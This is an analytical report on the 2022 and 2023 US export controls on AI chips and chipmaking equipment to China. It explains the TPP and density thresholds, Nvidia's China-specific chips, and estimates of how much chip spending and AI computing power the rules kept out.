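# How much of China's chip supply the 2022 and 2023 US export controls cut off, and what a gradual gap in computing power would mean

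## What did the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make those chips. It tightened the restrictions in October 2023. Both rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rules set numerical limits rather than banning all AI chips, and a seller needs a licence to send China a chip that reaches those limits. How much supply the rules cut off therefore depends on where the limits lie and how close a chip designer can get without reaching them. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, designed chips that came very close.

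### What AI chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does very many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games. GPUs suit AI because the main computation in AI is multiplying grids of numbers, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), and a GPU can do many of the small multiplications at once. In 2017 Nvidia added special circuits for multiplying grids. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids in one tick of the chip's clock, doing 64 multiplications, each with an addition.

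Companies use the chips to build AI models, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. During training, the chips process huge amounts of text or images and gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions.

Data centres link thousands of chips together mainly to train models. A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia's H100, its top chip of 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days, though in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting.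 *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gave 100,000 GPUs as the possible size of a state-of-the-art data centre at the end of 2024.

When training is divided among many chips, they have to combine their adjustments to the model after each small step, so slow links between them delay the whole run. Inference usually needs far fewer chips for any one answer, but those chips have to read the model's numbers from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast they work. CSIS points out that an expensive chip with slow memory sits idle while it waits for data.

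### The October 2022 limits

The chip controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that reached both of two limits, one for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of their links to other chips.

Measuring speed is slightly awkward, because chips can work with numbers of different lengths and shorter numbers go faster. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers will typically do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS dealt with this by multiplying speed by length:

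total processing performance (TPP) = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Both of those speeds come to 4,800, and 4,800 was the limit. If the product differs from one number format to another, the highest value counts. (The name TPP arrived only with the 2023 rule; the 2022 text has "bits x TOPS" for the same thing.)

The link limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions and all the chip's connections except those to memory. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains that this limit confined the rule to chips that data centres network together, so that China could keep buying fast chips for games consoles and other single machines.

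The A100 was Nvidia's best AI chip until the H100 replaced it. Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a link speed of 600 GB/s.

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was 4 percent over the speed limit and its link speed was exactly at the link limit, so the rule covered it. The rule also covered the much faster H100. BIS reviewed most licence applications for such chips under a "presumption of denial", which CSIS judged to be effectively a ban.

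Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic performance but cut its link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule required a licence only for chips that reached both the TPP limit and the 600 GB/s limit, so the A800 needed none, even though its TPP was still 4,992. The H800 was a similar modification of the H100, with a slower link and also slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters to scientists but hardly at all to AI. It needed no licence either, despite having more than three times the TPP limit. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, dates the A800 to October 2022, the month of the rule, and the H800 to late 2022.

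The A800 and H800 kept all of the arithmetic performance, which is most of what a buyer pays for, but their links to other chips were slower. The A800 lost a third of the A100's link speed, and the H800 lost somewhat more than half of the H100's 900 GB/s. Engineers could make up for some of that loss in software. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and reorganised its computations around the slower links.

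### The October 2023 limits

BIS came round to much the same view. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) it conceded that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new limits, in force from November 17, 2023, dropped the link test altogether, as the National Law Review noted at the time. In its place came a measure of how much speed a designer packs into each piece of silicon:

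performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic silicon, in square millimetres

BIS said it added the density measure because companies could get around a TPP limit alone by selling smaller chips for buyers to join together. If Nvidia had split the A100 into three chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have had a third of the area, so the density would have stayed at about 6.

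Since then the controls have covered a data-centre chip that meets any one of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the density
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 and a performance density below 5.92 form a lower tier. For these, the 2023 rule let exporters notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the controls if their TPP is below 4,800.

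The A800 and H800 are restricted under the first condition because they kept the full arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100. The H20, which Nvidia announced in November 2023, does not meet that condition. It is an H100 with fewer working cores, and its peak is 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second from 814 square millimetres of silicon.

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is a little over 1 percent below 2,400, so the third condition does not apply. Its TPP is above 1,600, but a chip at that level is restricted only if its density is at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. The October 2023 limits therefore did not cover the H20. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the chip was designed specifically to comply with the limits, and the narrow margins make that hard to doubt.

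The table compares the five chips. Its speeds, links and areas are Nvidia's figures for the server versions, and TPP and density are calculated with the BIS formulas.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | free | covered |
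| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | covered | covered |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | free | covered |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | free | free |

The H20's links are back at 900 GB/s. Once BIS stopped testing link speed, Nvidia had no reason to hold it down.

Even so, the 2023 limits are far tighter. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States in 2025 with the best one that each set of limits would allow into China. The American buyer's chip had 3.54 times the TPP of the chip allowed under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the chip allowed under the limits in force in 2025, which for processors are those of October 2023. These ratios don't translate directly into a national shortfall, because a buyer can make up part of the gap by purchasing more chips. Under a fixed limit the gap widens as chips improve, and the 16-bit speed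 of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It had also seen reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad, but it only asked the industry for comments on the renting of computing power.

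### Machines, foreign factories and the stated aim

Limits on chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could buy the machines to make the same chips at home. The 2022 rule therefore also restricted chipmaking equipment, with a threshold for each type of product. According to CSIS, the rule covered equipment for making processors with transistors that stand up from the silicon like fins (in practice, the 16-nanometre generation and finer), working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres and finer, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. Factories already producing at those levels lost access to a much wider range of American tools. The machines that BIS added in 2023 serve, with limited exceptions, only processors of the 16/14-nanometre class, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). To stop Chinese designers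 from having restricted chips made elsewhere, such as in Taiwan, BIS used its foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on American machines or software, so the rule covers AI chips above the limits wherever they are made.

BIS presented the controls as narrow. Their stated purpose was to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance, through a "calibrated approach, focused on key, cutting-edge technologies" that would not unduly interfere with trade. CSIS likewise counts continued sales of less advanced chips, and the income they bring American firms, among the policy's aims. But its analysis of the 2022 rule described the policy towards large parts of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill". Both descriptions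 can be true because the controls cover a narrow range of products but apply to the whole country. They include civilian buyers because Washington had concluded that it could not sell to Chinese companies without also supplying the Chinese military.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Chinese companies have a mixture of A100s, A800s, H800s, H20s and Chinese-made chips. A simple count of them would be meaningless, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's. For the A100 that is 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.32, and Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 147,645 A100s as roughly 46,500 H100e. For the H20 it is 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15, so nearly seven H20s equal one H100e.

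The unit is convenient but crude because it leaves out memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and about a fifth more bandwidth, so the 0.15 figure understates how useful an H20 is for running a finished model. The same omission affects the world totals. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

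H100e also doesn't account for software or the speed of connections between chips. An H800 counts as a full H100e, although a large training run on H800s has to work around connections less than half as fast as the H100's. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a customer who leaves it has to solve what CSIS calls "incredibly hard software problems" that Nvidia has already solved. A Chinese chip with the same peak speed will therefore tend to do less useful work, at least until its software catches up. The unit works well for comparing Nvidia chips for training, but it understates the H20's value for inference and probably overstates the value of Huawei's Ascend chips.

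### Later changes to the rules

The Congressional Research Service is the source for the entries below unless otherwise noted. The Entity List is the BIS list of organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled goods.

- January 17, 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the October 2022 controls to Macau.
- October 2024: BIS opened its programme for pre-approved buyers to data centres around the world.
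- December 2, 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, together with more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, as CSIS reported.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips.
- March 2025: BIS added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
- April 2025: The US government stopped sales of the H20, by Epoch AI's dating.
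- May 2025: BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US controls.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and of AMD's MI308, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS ended the pre-approved status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, with effect from December 31, and added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
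- December 2025: The US government agreed to sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers for a 25 percent fee, as Del Sozzo and colleagues report.
- November 19, 2026: A rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

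## What share of China's chip purchases did the rules cover?

The chips restricted in October 2022 made up less than 1 percent of China's spending on chips that year. They were probably around two-fifths of Nvidia's data-centre sales to China, and they included practically all of the fastest AI chips. These estimates start from a warning Nvidia gave investors a few weeks before the rule came out.

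### Nvidia's $400 million warning

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China or Russia. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing on August 31 and warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. The October rule then set general limits that covered the same chips.

Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter ending in October, which it had already given investors, included about $400 million in possible sales to China that might now need a licence. None of that sum concerned Russia, where Nvidia had no customers. S&P Global, the credit-rating firm, noted that Nvidia stood to lose the money if customers did not want its alternative products. Nvidia also said in its filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, that it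 had no assurance of getting licences, or of getting them in time.

Four such quarters would total $1.6 billion. US officials also told AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, to stop exporting its MI250 AI chip to China. AMD expected no substantial effect on its business, so adding AMD would hardly change the total.

### The share of all chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade body, put chip sales in China at $180.3 billion in 2022, according to EMSNow's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 3.2% in 2022 Despite Second-Half Slowdown*. That was nearly a third of the world total.

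1.6 ÷ 180.3 = 0.9 percent

China's customs agency counted a much larger total for 2022, 538.4 billion imported chips worth $415.6 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's chip imports plunge in 2022 amid zero-Covid supply chain disruption* (2023).

1.6 ÷ 415.6 = 0.4 percent

The result is the same for the nine months before the rule. China imported $316.9 billion of chips from January to September (Cao 2022, *China's chip imports shrank 13 per cent from January to September*). Nvidia's restricted sales over those three quarters would be $1.2 billion, or about 0.4 percent of that total.

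The two denominators differ partly because customs officials count every chip that enters China, including those that later leave. China exported $153.9 billion of chips in 2022, and some of those had presumably come in from abroad for packaging or resale. Subtracting exports from imports leaves $261.7 billion, which raises the restricted share to 0.6 percent. The SIA's smaller total still includes chips that factories in China put into phones and laptops for foreign buyers. All of these totals are therefore larger than the value of the chips China keeps for its own use, and the restricted share of those chips is higher than the percentages calculated here.

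The $1.6 billion in the numerator also probably includes some sales that never entered the customs total for chips. Nvidia sells many AI chips already mounted on circuit boards or built into servers, which customs officials generally class as computer equipment.

None of this changes the order of magnitude of the share, because most chips are cheap and have nothing to do with AI. The average chip China imported in 2022 cost 77 cents. An A100 cost thousands of dollars, but China needed few of them compared with the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

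The larger problem is that the $1.6 billion figure predates the boom in AI spending. The H100 had only started shipping in the quarter that Nvidia's warning covered, according to Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* shows that its data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next. If Chinese purchases of the A100 and H100 had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $5.1 billion. *China's Chip Imports See Record 15.4% Plunge in 2023* reports that China's chip imports fell to $349.4 billion that year, so these purchases would have been about 1.5 percent of the total.

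China's actual loss was smaller than any of these figures. Nvidia told investors in November 2022 that it had largely made up for the restrictions by selling alternative products to China, so most of the buyers affected in that first quarter seem to have bought something else from Nvidia. The $1.6 billion is an estimate of the spending the rule covered.

There are few other published estimates of the share, and the two closest measure something different. The Congressional Research Service used licence data for 2020, when US exports to China totalled $124.6 billion. Of these exports, $22.6 billion involved technologies on the BIS control list, and BIS required licences for $478 million of that $22.6 billion. The licensed portion was 0.4 percent of all US exports to China, which is close to the customs result only by coincidence. The licence data cover goods of every kind, in a year before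 the chip rules. They also exclude goods that don't count as US exports. TSMC makes all of Nvidia's A100s and H100s in Taiwan (Hetzner 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*), so a large part of the trade in those chips need not pass through the United States.

Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) describes how to estimate the sales lost by American companies that make chipmaking machines. One version assumes that their Chinese sales fall in proportion to the share of China's chipmaking capacity that the controls affect. That is reasonable for machines, but it doesn't give a share of chip purchases. Applied Materials, one of the largest of these companies, expected to lose about $400 million in a single quarter, the same amount as Nvidia.

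### The share of AI chips

A company training an AI model can't replace an A100 with a 77-cent chip made for a washing machine. So the effect of the controls on AI is best measured as a share of China's spending on AI chips for data centres.

No official series measures that spending, but Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate. Nvidia (2022) reported $3.83 billion in data-centre revenue, which includes AI chips and the equipment that links them, for the quarter of the warning. The $400 million was about a tenth of that. Nvidia later said that China and other places under the restrictions had been providing about a quarter of its data-centre revenue (Fortune, 2023). If the share was the same in late 2022, Nvidia's data-centre sales to China were at most about $960 million in the quarter, and the A100 and H100 made up roughly two-fifths of them. The rest was slower chips and networking equipment.

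The rule covered far more when measured by quality. CSIS judged it effectively a ban on the best AI chips, and Chinese buyers had no equal substitute. Gregory Allen, an AI chip specialist at CSIS, said in Radio Free Asia's *US expands chip export ban to China* in October 2023 that even Nvidia's reduced-performance chips for China were more powerful than any alternative then available. The market research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would reach 50 percent of China's AI chip market only in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

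The October 2023 rule restricted those reduced chips too, and this time the effect on Nvidia's sales was plain. China's share of its data-centre revenue fell from as much as a quarter to a "mid-single-digit percentage", as Lim (2024), in *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*, reported. Nvidia's accounts make it possible to turn the shares into approximate dollars:

| | August–October 2023 | November 2023–January 2024 |
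|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue, worldwide | $14.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
| China's share | about 25 percent | about 5 percent |
| Data-centre sales to China | about $3.6 billion | about $0.9 billion |

The first column is probably a little too high, because the one-quarter share included other restricted destinations. Growth elsewhere explains only a small part of the drop, since China's share would still have been about 20 percent in the later quarter if sales there had stayed at $3.6 billion. Nvidia attributed the decline to the licensing requirements. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company had "immediately paused" and then reset what it offered in China. According to Lim, some buyers were also losing interest because Nvidia's latest reduced chips were now closer in performance to cheaper Chinese ones.

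Stronger demand in other regions more than made up for Nvidia's lost Chinese sales, as the company had expected. Its total revenue rose 22 percent in the quarter when its Chinese data-centre sales collapsed, although China's Commerce Ministry had said in October 2023 that American chip companies had "suffered huge losses". Nvidia, the largest seller of the restricted chips, was short of supply and could sell to other buyers, but its Chinese customers had no comparable second supplier.

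Announcing the October 2023 rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that "the vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted", as Fortune's *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023) reported. The figures support her, even on a high estimate of what the rule covered. If it had covered everything that Nvidia's data-centre business was selling to China, at $3.6 billion a quarter, that would have been about $14.5 billion a year, or 4 percent of China's chip imports in 2023. Raimondo also said that China would go on importing "billions of dollars" of chips, though its imports that year were in the hundreds of billions.

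But we can learn very little about AI from a count of all semiconductors. The policy was aimed at the most sophisticated chips, so almost any measure based on China's total purchases will make it look negligible. In July 2023 Raimondo said that the policy was not about "denying them commodity technology", according to *US commerce chief says China export controls will hit companies’ revenue*. She accepted that the rules would cost American companies some revenue, but thought they were worth it.

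### Did the controls cause the fall in chip imports?

China's chip imports fell in 2022 and again in 2023, and some observers took this as a sign that the controls were working. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Tech Sanctions Against China Are Starting to Bite Hard* cited customs data showing a 22 percent drop in chip imports from a year earlier. Emily Benson of CSIS, quoted in the article, made the narrower and more defensible claim that the controls seemed to be making "certain inputs" harder and more expensive to get.

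The decline began well before the rule but steepened after October. From January to August 2022 China imported 12.8 percent fewer chips than in the same months of 2021, according to Shen (2022), and the first drop came in January and February. The monthly figures below are the differences between successive year-to-date totals in the customs data. The totals come from Shen, Cao, the South China Morning Post (2022), a later report by Cao (2022) and, for the end of the year, Gao.

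| Month | Chips imported in 2021 (billions) | Chips imported in 2022 (billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 54.4 | 47.6 | −12.5% |
| October | 49.6 | 40.9 | −17.5% |
| November | 54.2 | 40.5 | −25.3% |
| December | 53.5 | 39.9 | −25.4% |

The rule's timing makes it a plausible cause of the steeper decline, but the sales it affected look too small to explain it. China imported 97 billion fewer chips in 2022 than in 2021. Nvidia's annualised figure of $1.6 billion would buy only 320,000 A100s, even at the low price of $5,000 each. The gap is much smaller in money, but China's import bill still fell by roughly $65 billion in 2023, about forty times Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's sales to China were also probably rising for most of that time. If China's share stayed near a quarter, they came to about $7 billion in the nine months to October 2023, compared with less than $4 billion in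 the whole of the previous fiscal year.

The rule could have reduced other imports indirectly, since a company that can't get AI chips for a data centre won't need the memory and networking chips to go with them. This effect was probably small in late 2022, because Nvidia was replacing most of the restricted sales with other products.

A worldwide slump in chip sales explains much more. Global sales in the last quarter of 2022 were 14.7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to TechNode (2023). Chip companies had record sales early in the year, when customers were still buying heavily after the pandemic, and then demand dropped. China also had factory disruption under its zero-Covid policy, weak demand for consumer electronics and stocks of unsold chips. Nvidia told investors in November 2022 that demand in China "remains soft", apart from the restrictions.

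Output from China's own chip factories fell 9.8 percent in 2022, the first decline since 2009, JW Insights reported. In September, before the rule, it was already down 16.4 percent from a year earlier. If the controls had left Chinese buyers short of ordinary chips, domestic factories should have received more orders and produced more.

The second rule, which took effect in November 2023, was far tighter for AI chips, and Nvidia's data-centre sales to China fell by about three-quarters. Yet China imported about 2 percent more chips in the last quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, judging by the full-year figures and the nine-month totals in the South China Morning Post's *China’s chip imports decline 15% in first nine months of 2023* (2023). The value of those imports was within about 2 percent of the year before. The last quarter of 2022 was weak, but the comparison still shows that a severe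 cut in AI chip sales has little effect on the total.

*Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*, by US Federal Reserve economists Caines, Jeon and Quijano (2025), similarly attributes the fall in China's total chip imports partly to the end of the pandemic boom in goods. It finds that the sanctions left China's access to legacy chips (those made with older processes, at 28 nanometres and above) largely unaffected. These make up most of China's chip imports.

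The monthly values behind their charts, in the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking, Accessible Data*, are three-month averages. Imports peaked at $39.9 billion in February 2022, 39 percent above the pre-pandemic trend, then fell to $33.5 billion by October and to a low of $28.1 billion in January 2023. A little over half of the fall therefore came before the rule could have had much effect, although the rest came faster. By February 2024 imports had recovered to $30.7 billion, within 2 percent of the trend. These figures show no clear sign of a lasting loss of chips in general.

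Caines and colleagues did find one sign of an effect, in Taiwan's exports. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, so a restriction on AI chips should show up there first. In April 2023, Taiwan's chip exports to China were 23 percent below their October 2022 level, while its exports to everyone else were down 2 percent. By February 2024, the declines were 14 percent and 5 percent. The economists read the larger drop in exports to China as "suggesting some impact" from the sanctions, which seems fair.

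Weaker demand inside China would produce the same pattern, though, and it also reduced sales by suppliers that the chip limits barely affected. In the first nine months of 2023, China's imports of all goods from South Korea fell 23 percent, more than the 20 percent fall in its imports from Taiwan. South Korea's main chip export is memory, and the United States did not then restrict sales of memory chips to ordinary Chinese buyers.

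## How much AI computing power did the rules keep out of China?

If China had kept its 2022 share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Chinese companies would have bought about 1.7 million H100e more than they legally did between January 2023 and October 2025. A reasonable range is 1.1 million to 2.4 million. Most of this shortfall came after the 2023 rule, and very little dates from the 2022 rule. Since the second half of 2025, some of it has been the Chinese government's own choice.

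### Legal purchases by period

No company publishes its AI chip sales by model and country, so all of these figures are estimates. The fullest count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its figures for foreign chips come largely from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter from AI computing products, splits it among chip models using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price.

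| Period of sale | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

AMD chips add another 22,000 H100e, from about 3,000 MI250X chips before the first rule and 32,500 MI308X chips, a rival to the H20. This brings the total to a little over 460,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's 90 percent confidence range is 395,000 to 570,000.

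In the year between the two rules, Chinese companies bought 155,000 H100e of computing power from Nvidia, two and a half times what they had bought in the more than two years before the first rule. The number of chips rose by only a fifth, but about half of the chips bought between the rules were H800s, each with the arithmetic speed of three A100s. The first rule did not stop Chinese buyers from moving to Nvidia's new generation at the same time as everyone else.

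The A100 figure is the least reliable in the table. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so its Chinese sales are harder to isolate than those of the later chips, which Nvidia designed for China alone. Epoch AI's Nvidia data also begin only in 2022, about a year and a half after the A100 came out. But the comparison would hold even if this figure were far off. Chinese companies would have had to buy about 490,000 A100s to match the computing power they bought in the following year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 589,000 A100s worldwide from February to September 2022, so 490,000 for China alone looks far too high, even over a longer period.

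Nvidia's accounts also suggest that the first rule had little effect on the volume of sales. According to NVIDIA's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2024), China provided 19 percent of data-centre revenue in the fiscal year to January 2023 and 14 percent in the next. But the second year includes the quarter after the October 2023 rule, when the share was only about 5 percent. Taking that quarter out gives the share for the nine months before it:

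(14% × $47.5 billion − 5% × $18.4 billion) ÷ ($47.5 billion − $18.4 billion) ≈ 20 percent

China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had therefore not fallen at all in the first year of controls.

### A level flow in a growing market

On October 23, 2023, before the second rule's official start date, the US government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to five of its products, including the A800 and H800. When Nvidia published its annual report a few months later, it had received no licences to ship restricted products to China. It had begun shipping alternatives, but only in small volumes.

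In the eighteen months from October 2023 to April 2025, Chinese companies bought 224,000 H100e in H20s, or about 149,000 a year, compared with 155,000 in the year before. So the second rule only slightly reduced the yearly flow of computing power, but it stopped that flow from growing while supply to everyone else grew rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

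Chips designed for China made up 13 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold in 2023, 4 percent in 2024 and 1 percent in the first ten months of 2025. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell much less, because Chinese buyers paid more for the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the H20, one of these chips, brought in about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products while it was on sale. An H20 cost about $12,200 in 2024 and an H100 about $28,200, but an H20 does only 15 percent as much arithmetic, so Chinese buyers were paying about $82,000 for the computing power of one H100, nearly three times what other buyers paid.

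The H20 was a better buy for inference than that price suggests, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for that purpose. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, a quarter of all the AI chips it sold that year. In 2024, the second rule had fairly little effect on companies that mainly needed to run finished models but a far larger one on those that wanted to train large models, because training depends much more on arithmetic speed.

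Nvidia estimated that inference already accounted for about 40 percent of its data-centre revenue in the fiscal year to January 2024. So the 4 percent share for 2024 describes China's access to new training capacity fairly well, but greatly understates its access to new inference capacity.

### What China might have bought

The simplest way to estimate how much computing power the rules kept out is to give China a constant share of Nvidia's sales and subtract what Chinese companies actually bought. This assumes that Chinese buyers would have chosen the same mix of chips as other customers and paid the same prices, so that 19 percent of the revenue would have bought 19 percent of the computing power. It also assumes that Nvidia's total output would have stayed the same, so that each extra chip for China would have come out of another customer's order. The most doubtful assumption is that Chinese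 spending would have grown as fast as everyone else's.

The middle case for China's share is 19 percent, its share in the fiscal year to January 2023. The high case is 25 percent, the top of a range given by two sources. In MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says China and the other affected destinations provided 20 to 25 percent of data-centre revenue. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same range for China alone before the controls. The low case is 13 percent, roughly the share that Chinese companies still provided when the H20 was the best chip they could buy.

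The table's figures are in thousands of H100e. The first two columns are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the last three are the worldwide figure multiplied by each share.

| | Nvidia's sales worldwide | China-specific chips sold | China at 13% | China at 19% | China at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,096 | 146 | 142 | 208 | 274 |
| 2024 | 3,324 | 144 | 432 | 632 | 831 |
| January–October 2025 | 6,691 | 80 | 870 | 1,271 | 1,673 |
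| Total | 11,111 | 370 | 1,444 | 2,111 | 2,778 |

Chinese companies bought 370,000 H100e. Without the rules, they would have bought 1.1 million more in the low case, 1.7 million more in the middle case and 2.4 million more in the high case. In the middle case, they got less than a fifth of what they would have bought without the rules.

In the middle case, most of the shortfall came in 2025. It was about 60,000 H100e in 2023, mostly in the last quarter, after the second rule, then about 490,000 in 2024 and nearly 1.2 million in the first ten months of 2025. BIS did not lower the speed limits between 2023 and 2025, but Nvidia introduced its Blackwell chips and sold very large numbers of them to customers outside China. One of these chips, the B200, does about two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100.

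Holding Nvidia's output constant probably makes these estimates a little low. The H20 is a cut-down H100, so Nvidia could presumably have sold some of those 1.5 million chips as full H100s. But the estimates leave out the chips Chinese companies smuggled, the computing power they rented abroad and the extra chips they bought from Huawei to make up the loss. China's total computing power therefore fell short by less than its legal purchases of Nvidia chips did.

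The underlying counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI says most of its 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. In a separate analysis, it cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million GPUs to China in 2024, close to the 963,000 H20s in its database. This is a weak check, because Epoch AI relies on some of the same press reports for the prices it uses.

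Estimates for 2025 differ widely. Epoch AI's figures imply sales of about 533,000 H20s. Tom's Hardware reported that IDC, a market research firm, counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards, or 55 percent of the Chinese market. The estimates probably differ partly because Epoch AI leaves out gaming chips and Nvidia's less powerful data-centre cards. If all 2.2 million cards had been as fast as the H20, they would have come to about 330,000 H100e, or 5 percent of Nvidia's worldwide sales from January to October. That would lower the middle-case shortfall for 2025 from 1.2 million H100e to about 940,000, but it wouldn't change the conclusion.

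### Would Chinese companies have spent that much?

One objection is that Chinese companies might not have kept up with the American spending boom. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours the controls, reports that US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. At seven to one, the Chinese companies account for 12.5 percent of the combined spending, which is almost exactly the low case. At nine to one, they account for 10 percent, and the shortfall would be about 750,000 H100e.

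McGuire answers that Chinese companies spend little because they can't get the chips. This has some merit, since a company has no reason to build a huge data centre it can't fill, and the chips are a large part of the cost. Chinese spending also grew quickly even when the chips on offer were poor value. China's 19 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came to about $2.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023. In 2024 Chinese companies spent nearly $12 billion on H20s, about four times as much.

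Later evidence also suggests unmet demand. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in November 2026 described Chinese AI companies turning customers away. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read.

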